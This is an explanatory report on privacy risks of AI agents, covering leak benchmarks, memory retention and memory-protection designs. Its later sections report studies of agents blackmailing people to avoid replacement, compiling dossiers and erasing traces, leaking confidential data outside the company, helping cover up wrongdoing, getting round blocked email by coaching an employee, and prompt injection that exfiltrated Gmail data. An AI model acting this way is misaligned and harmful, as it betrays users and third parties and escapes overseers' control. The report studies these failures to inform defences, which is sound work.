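Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives results for four small models. Training reduced the leak rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 52.9% to 33.9%, while its helpfulness barely changed, from 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3. For Mistral-7B, prompting alone reduced leaks but cut helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17, and training raised it to 1.84. Llama-3.1-8B leaked about as often after training as before. Training helped somewhat, but three of the four models still leaked in about a third of cases.

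Lan and colleagues' reward checks whether particular words or values appear in the answer, so it might miss a paraphrase. Tamber and colleagues instead had 599 people compare pairs of agent messages, mark leaks and omissions, and explain their choices. During training, a judge model is given these comments before it compares new answers to the same task. This training cut the leak rate of a small Nemotron model from 56.1% to 28.6% and raised the share of its answers with neither a leak nor an omission from 19.1% to 32.6%. That share was only 21.9% with Lan and colleagues' method, and 63.2% for GPT-5.5 without any of this training.

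When Gupta and colleagues tested the trained Nemotron model, it used 76.2% of the inappropriate facts and gathered fewer of the necessary ones than large general models did. This does not show that the training failed, because they compared the model with much larger ones and not with its untrained version. But an operator today would do better to check the output of a strong general model than to replace it with a small specialised one.

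### Disputed answer keys

All these results depend on someone's judgment of which facts were inappropriate to share. In one of Goel and Gurevych's live runs, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a colleague "a quick message with the remaining". The model sent all twelve items, including the ones about the plumber and the vet. The answer key counts four of the items as leaks, but a user could reasonably say that the agent did what it was told.

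People disagree about such cases fairly often. In Tamber and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked information. The researchers acknowledge that the disagreement may reflect different but legitimate norms as well as careless labelling. Human reviewers agreed with 82.5% to 95.0% of Fu and colleagues' labels. For Gupta and colleagues' labels, reviewers agreed with 86.5% of those on appropriateness and 80.6% of those on who may see a fact.

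Violation rates are especially sensitive to disputed labels, because a single one can turn an acceptable message into a violation. If reviewers accept each label with 82.5% to 95% probability, and their doubts about different labels are independent, 19% to 54% of tasks with four sensitive facts contain at least one disputed label. The effect on the results is smaller, because a disputed label matters only if the agent discloses that fact. Still, a gap of a few points between two models means little. The gap between Opus 4.7 at 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98.3%, measured with the same key, is far too large for disputed labels to explain.

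*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, argues more fundamentally that neither surveys of people's preferences nor the text of statutes can stand in for privacy norms. A norm can serve the public even when some individuals dislike it, as when a disclosure protects public health. This objection would hold even if annotators agreed completely. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the relevant norms can be hard to identify in advance because an agent may work in many settings at once.

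Other researchers want more attention to individual preferences. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) distinguishes these from a community's norms and notes that little work deals with them. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), a study of how well people supervise agents, warns that measuring leaks by general norms alone can cause errors. Personal settings make sense for Ana's own information but are a poor guide to other people's, because an assistant that copied her preferences would be only as careful with Marek's diagnosis as she is.

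An employer can settle some of these questions by writing its own rules, which PrivacyChecker can apply. Rules aren't a complete answer, since adding a general privacy guideline lowered GPT-4o's leak rate only from 8.3% to 7.3% and did not lower it for a smaller Qwen model. The employer could also have staff label a sample of typical messages and test the agent on them. If staff disagree about a fact and a delay would do no harm, the agent should leave it out, because Ana can send it later but can't take it back once it's sent.

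## Limiting what the agent keeps

A reply that names Jonas and omits the diagnosis keeps Marek's illness from the pump manufacturer, but it doesn't delete the copies of the diagnosis that Ana's assistant made while writing it. If a copy is kept after the task, the assistant may retrieve it months later for a purpose Marek never considered, and each new task is another chance to leak it. Under the storage limitation principle, Ana's employer needs a reason for each copy it keeps.

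### Where the copies end up

Language models have no memory of their own. As the AEPD explains, developers add it as a separate component, such as a set of files or a database that the agent searches before it answers. Short-term memory lasts for one run, while long-term memory carries over to later sessions and can hold facts, past events or procedures. The AEPD also counts activity logs as a "shadow memory" because they hold much of the same information for the people who manage the system.

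Marek's diagnosis can reach all of these, as well as the summaries an agent writes to save space and the instructions it hands to other agents:

| Place | What it is for | How the diagnosis could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context | The text the model works from during a run | A search for "pumps" returns Marek's whole message |
| Memory of facts | A running profile of Ana and her work | "Marek has epilepsy, away until the 20th" |
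| Memory of events | Past tasks, kept as examples for later ones | The record of the reply to the manufacturer includes the message behind it |
| Memory of procedures | Rules the agent writes for itself | "Don't ask Marek to drive to site visits" |
| Summaries | Shorter versions of a long context | "Pump order: Jonas covering, Marek ill (epilepsy)" |
| Handoffs | Instructions to another agent | The request to the travel company for a taxi |
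| Logs | A record of prompts, tool calls and results | The search result, word for word |

The rule about driving would be the hardest to find again, because a search for "epilepsy" would miss it. A colleague who read the rule could still make a good guess at the condition.

Stored notes also go out of date. If nobody corrects the note about Marek's absence, the assistant may still send his work to Jonas the following month. The AEPD also warns that an agent's memory may hold enough to infer a profile of a third party, and expects organisations to design the memory so that people can see, correct and erase their data.

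### The Spanish guide's measures

The AEPD recommends dividing memory by purpose, case and user. At one extreme, an organisation puts everything into a single store and leaves the agent to decide what to use. At the other, each activity has its own memory, with a separate compartment for each case and user. The furniture shop could keep its returns policy where the chatbot can use it in every conversation, and keep the complaint about the broken chair in its own compartment. The chatbot would then have no access to the remark about the customer's mother when it talks to somebody else.

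The drawback is that the agent learns less. A customer who comes back about a different order may have to explain herself again, and the chatbot can't use one complaint to handle a similar one better unless someone first turns it into a general rule without personal data. The shop also has to decide how strictly to separate customers' data. The AEPD accepts anything from physically separate data stores to labels that a search takes into account. Labels are easier to set up, but one wrong label shows a note to the wrong customer.

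For components that several activities share, such as the language model, the AEPD advises a "no log" policy. The component records each request's source and type, but not its text. Each activity keeps the content it needs in its own log, under the controller's rules. This prevents everyone's data from accumulating in the model's log, but it means more work for the controller, which has to build and protect the separate logs. The company that runs the model will also have no transcript to examine when the agent gives a strange answer.

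Fixed retention periods are harder to apply than to explain. The AEPD wants them to vary with the category of data and the needs of each component, so a note about an absence might expire when the absence ends, while a record of a purchase stays for years. Someone has to define those categories. Each summary also has to keep the expiry date of its source material, or a diagnosis taken from a note will remain in the summary after the note is deleted. The AEPD also suggests automatically deleting unused entries and login details that the agent no longer needs.

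An organisation can also switch off long-term memory for a whole activity or only for its riskiest steps. The AEPD distinguishes this from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored, which leaves the data in place. But an agent without memory has to look things up again. Each time Ana asks about the pump order, her assistant may reopen Marek's message to find Jonas's name. That is still better for Marek than a permanent note, provided the searches don't each leave a full copy of the message in a log.

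### When users share a memory

Memory pooled across users can harm people even if nobody attacks it. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), using AppWorld, a simulated environment in which agents log in to everyday apps for 99 invented users. They put notes of 763 past logins from all the users into one store and retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, those five notes included somebody else's login. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes. Only giving each user a separate store removed the problem.

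The agents rarely used the logins they saw. DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the login as a fact about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. Measuring only what reached the context window would have overestimated the immediate damage, but the exposure still disclosed one user's password to a system working for another.

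In a later, much harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login, worded as if it were the user's own record. Each of the seven agents used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. They designed this as a worst case. When they put the user's own login back beside the other person's, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to none for Claude Sonnet 5.

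Adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes about earlier sessions reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Three of the seven agents had rarely misused these notes even without names, so the improvement came from the other four. However, when the memory contained no errors, agents completed three to five fewer tasks per model with the names added. Recording the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, so the name should come from the authenticated session and not from a model's guess. Such names are treated by So and colleagues as a second layer behind access control.

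*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results from MemLeak, an experiment with synthetic users. Splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking the owner of retrieved text each blocked leaks between users.

Ownership labels protect people less when they are not users. The labels record whose session produced a note, so Marek's diagnosis would be filed under Ana, and her assistant could retrieve it for any of her tasks. If she and Marek both used the company's assistant, the label would even keep Marek from seeing the note about him. To protect him, a label would need to record whom the note describes and the conditions on which he shared the information.

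### Keeping enough for an audit

An organisation that keeps very little may be unable to find out what its agent did. The AEPD wants records of the information an agent processed, the sources it consulted and the data it exchanged with outside services. It suggests recording the inputs, the data passed between steps and the settings that control the model's randomness, so that a decision can be repeated. Such a complete log would preserve Marek's message in full. But in the same guide, the AEPD advises organisations to log only what security and traceability require, replace names with codes, and set expiry dates.

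The log is another place from which Marek's diagnosis could leak, but without any record, nobody could tell him whether the assistant had read his message or sent it to a supplier. In 29 runs of the experiment by So and colleagues, the agent used another person's account and still passed the official check of whether it had done the task. In one of these runs, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card. Only a record of whose account each call had used revealed the mistake.

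For most purposes, the best compromise is to log the action but not the text. An entry could give the time, the purpose, the tool, an identifier for each message the assistant opened, and the recipient of anything it sent. That is enough to show that the assistant opened Marek's message on the 12th and wrote to the manufacturer a minute later. The original stays in Ana's mailbox, where an auditor with permission can read it.

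A bare log entry may not be enough to explain why the model included a particular detail, and it won't help if Ana has since deleted the message. Where an error could do serious harm, the employer could keep the full text for a few weeks in a separate store that only a few people can open. Even bare entries need some protection, since one showing that a neurology clinic wrote to Marek would suggest something about his health. The entries can also expose Ana. The AEPD warns that logs about users may go beyond what security requires and become "hyper-surveillance".

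### What a full memory does to later messages

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tests what happens when an assistant remembers a lot about someone and then writes on that person's behalf. It uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each about subjects such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms in an emergency room. For every task, the model receives all of that person's facts and has to write a complete message to the recipient.

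A fact can be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. Mireshghallah's team had GPT-5 label each pairing of fact and task from the viewpoint of three types of people, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it. They kept only the labels on which all three agreed and excluded the rest as ambiguous. On average, a task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

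The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that it included. These are the results for five of the eight models, with five responses to each task:

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
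| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. The rate reached 25.1% when the model answered each prompt five times, because it leaked different facts in different answers.

Some of that increase comes from the measure, which is cumulative and so can't fall as responses are added. If a fact has a probability *p* of appearing in any one response, its chance of appearing at least once in *n* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 5%, that is about 23% after five responses. So GPT-5 did not become more careless with use. But the cumulative figure is what matters to the person concerned, because they can't take a fact back once it has leaked. A single test of a memory system would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

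The models usually shared information from the right subject area, but too much of it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Other messages included information from an unrelated area, such as one that told an emergency room about a bonus.

This helps explain why privacy prompts did not solve the problem. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried three on GPT-5. The mildest stressed completing the task, the next asked for necessary information only, and the strictest demanded the absolute minimum and put privacy above everything else. Stricter wording reduced both violations and completeness. The model said less but did not get better at judging which financial facts the office needed. In the Qwen-3 family, increasing model size helped only up to a point. Reasoning before answering worked better,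 lowering violations with almost no loss of completeness in the one pair of models the team compared.

In another experiment, the team held the number of necessary facts constant for five of the profiles and gradually added facts that were inappropriate for the task. GPT-5's violations rose steadily while completeness stayed the same, so the extra memory added risk without benefiting that task. Since the same facts may be necessary for other tasks, this is a reason to load only the part of memory meant for the current purpose. Storing memory in separate compartments makes this possible.

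The profiles are synthetic, the models date from 2025, and the facts belong to the user, so the results don't show how often an assistant would reveal what it remembers about a colleague. A fact counted as leaked only if it appeared in full, so a hint at Marek's illness would not have counted. The problem may also return after an update. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark to test models after further training, and warns that training for helpfulness can lead a model to bring up private details, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

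### Removing private details before storage

If models can't be relied on to choose well from a full memory, a system can remove private details before saving anything. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, describe SP-Mem, which works as follows:

1. When the user says something worth remembering, the system looks for 37 types of private information, such as an email address.
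2. It replaces each exact value with a vaguer one. Depending on the type, it may substitute a name, mask part of a number, give a range, or have a language model write a more general description.
3. The vaguer version goes into the memory that the agent searches. The exact value goes into a protected store, and a key links the two.
4. For each later request, the system decides whether the task needs the exact value. If it does, the system asks the user for consent, and without consent it works from the vaguer version.

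In tests with 100 invented users, SP-Mem found 99.2% of the private values before storing them. When tasks needed only the user's preferences, such as a taste in food, models that received the whole history exposed exact private values in 16.0% of responses, compared with 0.33% with SP-Mem. When the task needed private data but the user had refused consent, the rate with SP-Mem was 1.1% to 1.2%. SP-Mem also used less than a third as much text as the full history, though slightly more than ordinary memory systems.

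It was less reliable at judging when to ask for permission. It never asked unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in roughly 8% to 16% of the tasks that needed private data, depending on the model. Wang, Si and colleagues also count a tie with a competing system as a success, which inflates the quality scores.

SP-Mem's weakness for Marek is that it asks the user for consent, so Ana could release his exact diagnosis without his knowing. The vaguer version might still be "a colleague with a neurological condition", which the tests would not count as an exposure because they count only exact values.

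*EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Marek asked for. The system labels each remembered event with the people who may hear about it, following rules the user has set. It can also add exceptions from the conversation, including people someone wanted to keep the matter from. The assistant could therefore save Marek's request for secrecy together with the fact, while an ordinary note would lose the request. In tests on Chinese-language social situations, the system reduced a leakage score from 0.738 to 0.180. It identified exactly who was allowed to know something in 68% of cases, up from 22%, but was still wrong in about a third.

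### Keeping only the answer

Suppose Ana asks her assistant whether she has a meeting reminder. It finds a notification with the sender's name, the time, an office address, a phone number and the full message. Any of these may help it recognise a reminder, but Ana only asked for a yes or no. An ordinary agent may copy the other details into its plan, summary and memory.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Purpose IR*, separate what an agent may use as evidence from what it may keep. Their system turns the user's request into a small program that specifies the permitted result. "IR" stands for intermediate representation, a programmer's term for a form between the original instructions and the running software. With *T* for the task and *O* for everything the agent observed, there are four steps:

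1. ***P* = Compile(*T*).** A small language model reads the request, but not the notification, and suggests what result it calls for. Ordinary software turns the suggestion into a program *P* and rejects it if it is malformed. Here *P* has one instruction, to check whether a meeting reminder exists, and its result is the only declared output. A general container such as "message body" can't be an output.
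2. ***B* = Bind(*P*, *O*).** The software searches the notification for the evidence *B* that the program needs.
3. ***C* = Interpret(*P*, *B*).** It runs the program and obtains the results *C*. The answer is yes, no, or unresolved if the evidence is missing or contradictory. In longer programs, later instructions can use earlier results but can't reopen the notification.
4. ***A* = Release(*P*, *C*).** It builds a new record *A* from the declared outputs alone. This record is what the agent can save or hand on, and here it contains only "meeting reminder: yes".

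The design has two formal properties. Release confinement means that every fact in the saved record belongs to a declared output and comes only from information that the program was authorised to use for that output:

*x* ∈ FactSem(*A*) ⇒ there is an *s* ∈ *S* such that *x* ∈ Sem(*C*<sub>*s*</sub>) and Prov(*x*) ⊆ Auth(Anc(*s*))

FactSem(*A*) is the set of facts in the record, *S* is the set of declared outputs, and Sem(*C*<sub>*s*</sub>) is the content of output *s*. Prov(*x*) is where the fact *x* came from. Anc(*s*) stands for the instructions that lead to *s*, and Auth for the information they may use. The proof traces a fact backwards from the record. Each instruction can use only earlier results or fixed values in the program, so the trace always ends at a fixed value or at evidence that the program requested. The phone number can't enter the record merely because it was in the same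 notification.

Purpose noninterference concerns differences that should not matter. Two observations are equivalent for a program, written *O*<sub>1</sub> ≡<sub>*P*</sub> *O*<sub>2</sub>, if they give the same result for every piece of evidence that feeds an output. The saved facts must then be the same:

*O*<sub>1</sub> ≡<sub>*P*</sub> *O*<sub>2</sub> ⇒ FactSem(*A*(*O*<sub>1</sub>)) = FactSem(*A*(*O*<sub>2</sub>))

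Suppose Ana asks who is handling the pump order, and Marek's message has two possible versions. One mentions epilepsy and the other a broken leg, but both name Jonas. The saved record has to be the same for both, so nobody who reads it later can tell which condition Marek had. The proof goes through the program in order. No instruction involves chance, so equal evidence gives equal results at each step and equal outputs at the end.

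Both properties hold only if the system compiled the purpose correctly. If the program for Ana's question mistakenly requests the reason for Marek's absence as well as the name of his replacement, "epilepsy" becomes an authorised output. The proofs would still be valid, but the assistant would have saved what Marek asked Ana to keep to herself. The proofs also assume that the software finds the requested evidence and copies nothing else into the record.

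Chen and colleagues tested Purpose IR on 1,200 cases in three agent frameworks. The saved record was free of unauthorised information in 99.6% of cases and contained what the task needed in 83.3%. Without protection, the figures were 24.7% and 80.5%, so the added privacy did not make the record less useful for the task. Purpose IR met both conditions in 83.3% of cases, compared with 55.8% for the best competing method with similar privacy. The privacy gain depended on building the record only from declared outputs. When the researchers removed that restriction, the share of records free of unauthorised information fell to 34.9%.

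These were mostly simple requests. On a separate set of 300 tasks that combined several results, the small language model led to the correct program for 194 tasks, and a much larger model did so for 288. None of the programs in that test released private information, which suggests that compilation errors more often lose a useful result than leak private information. On 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of agents' actions, the privacy rate was lower, at 86.6%.

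The system also recognises only registered kinds of result, such as a tracking number or a meeting link. Ana's employer would have to add "replacement contact" before the assistant could answer her question this way, and a request like "help me plan next month" would be hard to reduce to a list of permitted outputs. The two properties cover only the record that the agent reuses, so an operator still has to keep the full notification out of the logs.

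### Limiting what repeated answers reveal

An agent has to keep some private facts in memory because it needs them regularly. Suppose Ana has diabetes, and a meal-planning app asks her assistant for advice every day. Even if the assistant never mentions diabetes, the app could infer it from two weeks of suggestions that avoid sugar. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of leak with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one part of the data can change what an observer sees.

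In this system, only a trusted component reads the memory. For each question, it picks a "view" from a fixed public list, such as "give advice that takes blood sugar into account" or "give general advice". The choice is partly random, but more useful views are more likely to be picked. The model that writes the answer receives the view but not the memory. Each protected attribute has a privacy budget, and each choice uses up part of the budget for every attribute that the memory entries involved could reveal. If a choice would exceed a budget, the system uses the general view instead.

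Let *M* and *M*′ be two versions of the memory that differ only in the entries that could reveal an attribute *a*, such as diabetes. For any set 𝒪 of possible conversations, the actual conversation *τ* satisfies

Pr[*τ* ∈ 𝒪 | *M*] ≤ e<sup>*B*<sub>*a*</sub></sup> × Pr[*τ* ∈ 𝒪 | *M*′]

where *B*<sub>*a*</sub> is the total budget for the attribute. The same holds with *M* and *M*′ exchanged. It covers the whole conversation, even if the app chooses each question in light of the previous answers.

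The main tests used a budget of 2, which means the app's odds that Ana has diabetes can rise by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. An app that began with a 10% suspicion could therefore reach about 45%. This limit is fairly loose, but the measured leakage was much lower. With one of the models, a classifier trained to tell the two memories apart scored 0.49 after 16 questions, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.84 when the model saw the raw memory. Personalisation was nearly as good as with the raw memory, scoring 0.51 against 0.52, and a version that ignored the memory scored 0.43.

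The budget limits how long this lasts. In the main online setting, three choices use it up, and later questions involving the same attribute get the general view. The guarantee also requires a complete list of the memory entries that could reveal the attribute. For Marek, that list would have to include the rule about not asking him to drive. Nobody could reliably compile such a list for everyone mentioned in 12,000 messages. The guarantee also doesn't cover systems that retrieve entries based on their content, as most searches do.

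| System | What stays in memory | Protection | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Mem | Vaguer facts, with exact values in a protected store | No formal guarantee; few exact values exposed in tests | Detecting private values; the user's consent |
| Purpose IR | Only the results the task called for | Nothing beyond the authorised results enters the saved record | A correctly compiled purpose; accurate evidence |
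| DP-MemView | Everything | A limit on what an outside app can infer from all the answers together | A complete list of revealing entries; retrieval that ignores content |

Purpose IR suits Marek's case best, because the assistant has no reason to remember his diagnosis once it knows that Jonas is in charge. SP-Mem would store the exact diagnosis and control access to it, which makes more sense for details Ana will need again, such as her own passport number. DP-MemView is for facts like her diabetes, which an assistant has to use often but an outside app should not be able to infer.

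## Deciding what the agent may do with what it has seen

Limits on what an agent remembers protect people after a run ends, but the agent can still misuse information during the run, as when Ana's assistant leaves Marek off a site visit.

An agent can use a fact to its principal's advantage, obey an instruction that somebody else wrote, or report something that looks like wrongdoing. The stray payslip and the supplier's confidential price could each lead to all three:

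| Act | The payslip | The supplier's price |
|---|---|---|
| Using a fact | The assistant advises Ana to ask for a raise because a colleague earns more | It bargains a rival supplier down to just below the quoted price |
| Obeying an instruction | Payroll's email says "reply to confirm your bank details", and it replies | The quotation says "confirm by Friday", and it places the order |
| Reporting | A deduction looks unlawful, and it writes to the labour inspectorate | Two suppliers' prices match to the cent, and it writes to the competition authority |

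### Rules for human intermediaries

Lawyers sometimes receive documents that the other side sent by mistake. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4*, a model for state rules, a lawyer who knows or should know that a document relating to a client's case was sent by mistake must promptly notify the sender. The notice allows the sender to take protective measures, according to the comment in the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons*, which has the same wording as the model rule. Other law determines whether the lawyer must also return or delete the document.

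Some jurisdictions are stricter. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 4.4. Respect for Rights of Third Persons* forbids a lawyer who knows of the mistake to examine the material, and requires the lawyer to follow the sender's instructions or ask a tribunal to decide. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 4.4* forbids reading the material only if the lawyer knew of the mistake beforehand. Arizona's *Ethical Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others* requires the lawyer to preserve the status quo for a reasonable time so that the sender can act.

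These rules don't bind Ana, but they suggest that it's sensible to stop reading the payslip once the mistake is clear and to let payroll know.

The general law of agency protects third parties less. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the duties that people who act for others have under American law. Section 8.05 forbids an agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. That would protect Ana's secrets, but not those of the employee on the payslip. The duty of loyalty in section 8.01 could even favour using the payslip, because it requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit.

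Other sections limit this loyalty. An agent must stay within its authority, which depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wants. Its duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. Ana's company promised to keep the supplier's price confidential, so her assistant can't reasonably assume that she wants it to break the promise. The price may also be a trade secret, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) defines as business information valuable and secret enough to give an actual or potential economic advantage over others.

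Insider-dealing law directly restricts how information is used. In United States v. O'Hagan (1997), the Supreme Court held that a person commits securities fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone who knows or ought to know that they hold inside information from trading on it, whether for themselves or for someone else. If Ana's assistant managed her savings and saw a supplier's email mentioning an unannounced takeover, it could not trade the shares for her, even though only she would benefit.

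### Where the comparison fails

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when one person agrees to act for another under that person's control. Software can't agree to anything in this sense, and it can't lose a licence or pay damages. So the people and companies that build and use the agent have to turn such duties into settings and instructions.

A lawyer can stop reading a document after the first line, but when an agent opens a payslip, the salary is already in its context window by the time it could notice that the payslip belongs to someone else. A rule like Washington's would therefore achieve little for agents unless the search tool first returned only senders and subject lines.

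A law firm can't make its lawyers forget the other side's strategy once they have read it, but an operator can end the run, remove the payslip and start again with a clean context. This works only if the agent's memory holds no copy of the payslip.

The Minnesota comment leaves it to the lawyer's professional judgement whether to return a document voluntarily. A lawyer normally knows the case and can telephone a colleague, but an agent may have seen only one email from a long dispute and have no reliable way to tell whether the email is genuine. The same model may also be used in millions of mailboxes, so its poor judgement could affect many more people than one lawyer's would.

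### Using a fact to the principal's advantage

The supplier sent Ana the price so that she could compare it with others. Her assistant may therefore rank the quotations and recommend the cheapest, but it may not tell a rival supplier the price. Telling the rival "you would have to come down by 8%" is a harder case, because the rival can work out roughly what the competing offer was. Whether the promise of confidentiality forbids this depends on its wording, so Ana or her company's lawyers should decide.

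Ana has no proper use for anything in the payslip, but misuse of it could be hard to notice. The assistant might suggest that she ask for €300 a month more than it otherwise would have, without ever mentioning the colleague's salary. Its advice should be the same as if the payslip had never arrived. An operator can test this by making the same request several times with the payslip in the mailbox and several times without it.

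*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that used other people's files much more aggressively. The researchers put agents into simulated workplaces, with another AI system playing the people, and searched for serious failures. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro went through files synced from a user's former wife, compiled a dossier for his settlement claim, and then removed the traces. In another, it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. The agent was serving the user in both cases, so loyalty to the user did not protect the people whose files it used.

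The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, in which models used a private fact for a goal of their own. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced by a new model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

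Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models in one version of the scenario. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* quotes a message in which Gemini 2.5 Flash told everyone at the fictional company about new chief technology officer Kyle Johnson's affair, to stop him from shutting the model down.

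These rates aren't estimates for real offices, because the researchers planted both the threat and the means of blackmail, and few mailboxes contain both. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected a fictional AI to behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Still, nobody told the models to use the affair, which they had found while reading company email.

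Kutasov and colleagues also measured how much training changed this behaviour, averaging results across blackmail and two similar tests. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave advice, worked about as well.

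Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The models have improved, but by less than the score suggests. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

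### Obeying an instruction in someone else's message

A supplier who writes "confirm by Friday" is making Ana an offer. The assistant should tell her about the deadline, but it has no authority to accept. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction integrity as the principle that every action the agent takes must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The user can delegate some of this authority, for instance by telling the agent to follow a recipe on a website, but only for that job.

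The danger is greatest when the author is hostile. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) describes how instructions hidden in an email could make an OpenAI research agent leak a user's mail without the user doing anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw after researchers disclosed it, and there was no confirmed case of exploitation.

Some defences, such as CaMeL, rely on the design of the system. CaMeL works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so nothing in an email can add a step. Qu and colleagues rate it as fully enforcing instruction integrity. They give only partial credit to software that tries to detect hidden instructions, because an attacker can find wording that the detector misses.

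A message can also influence an agent without containing an instruction. Suppose Ana's assistant is comparing quotations, and one supplier adds that "leading manufacturers consider us the most reliable source of pumps". Qu and colleagues require that such text leave the decision unchanged:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

*q* is Ana's request, *d* is the set of quotations, *δ* is the added text and *J* is the agent's decision. The rule covers only text that is irrelevant to the right answer, so a genuine safety certificate may change the ranking. CaMeL does not enforce this rule, since a recommendation can be biased even when every tool call was permitted. The assistant should therefore show Ana the prices and terms along with its recommendation.

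The payslip puts two sensible rules in conflict. Suppose payroll's email ends with "If you received this in error, delete it and tell us." Under New Hampshire's rule, a lawyer would follow the sender's instructions, but instruction integrity forbids the agent to act on them. Obeying automatically would be risky because anyone who wanted to remove evidence from Ana's mailbox could send a false deletion request. Arizona's rule suggests a compromise. The assistant can move the message to a locked folder, if Ana's employer has authorised this in advance, and leave deletion to a person. If the request was false, someone can restore the message.

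### Reporting suspected wrongdoing

An agent that reads company mail will occasionally find something that looks illegal, and it will usually lack the facts to be sure. A strange deduction on a payslip might be court-ordered maintenance, and matching quotations from two companies might both come from the manufacturer's published list price. If the agent wrote to the authorities, it would expose a colleague's finances or accuse two companies of a crime based on a few lines of text.

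Lynch and colleagues tested how models behave when the evidence is stronger. In one scenario, a founder named Marcus is closing his company and asks an agent on his laptop to send investors a final distribution notice. The files show a $35,000 payment to Marcus himself and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice until she approves the figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice, found more evidence, and passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer. After Marcus told it to stop taking actions, it warned the investors not to rely on the notice.

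The agent had acted irreversibly on private information, though the investors might have been grateful. If it had been mistaken, it would have put its own user in serious legal danger. Lynch and colleagues conclude that it should have refused to help any further.

Other runs failed in the opposite direction, with the agent creating or altering company records in ways that could hide evidence against Marcus. GPT-5.5 did this in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. An operator who trains or instructs an agent never to report anything has to make sure the agent doesn't conclude that it should help with a cover-up.

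In another scenario, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and its leadership tells the agent to drop its objections. Agents disclosed confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of its 20 runs, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did. Twenty runs are too few to prove a model safe, because even for a model with no leaks, the 95% confidence interval extends to a leak rate of about 16%.

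That count also leaves out a less direct route, in which the agent tries to persuade someone else to send the message. Blocking the agent's outgoing email does not prevent this. When the company's systems blocked its email to outside auditors, Claude Opus 4.5 turned to a hesitant junior employee. It gave her the evidence, told her which outside channels a human could use, and helped her word an innocent-looking question to researchers at other companies.

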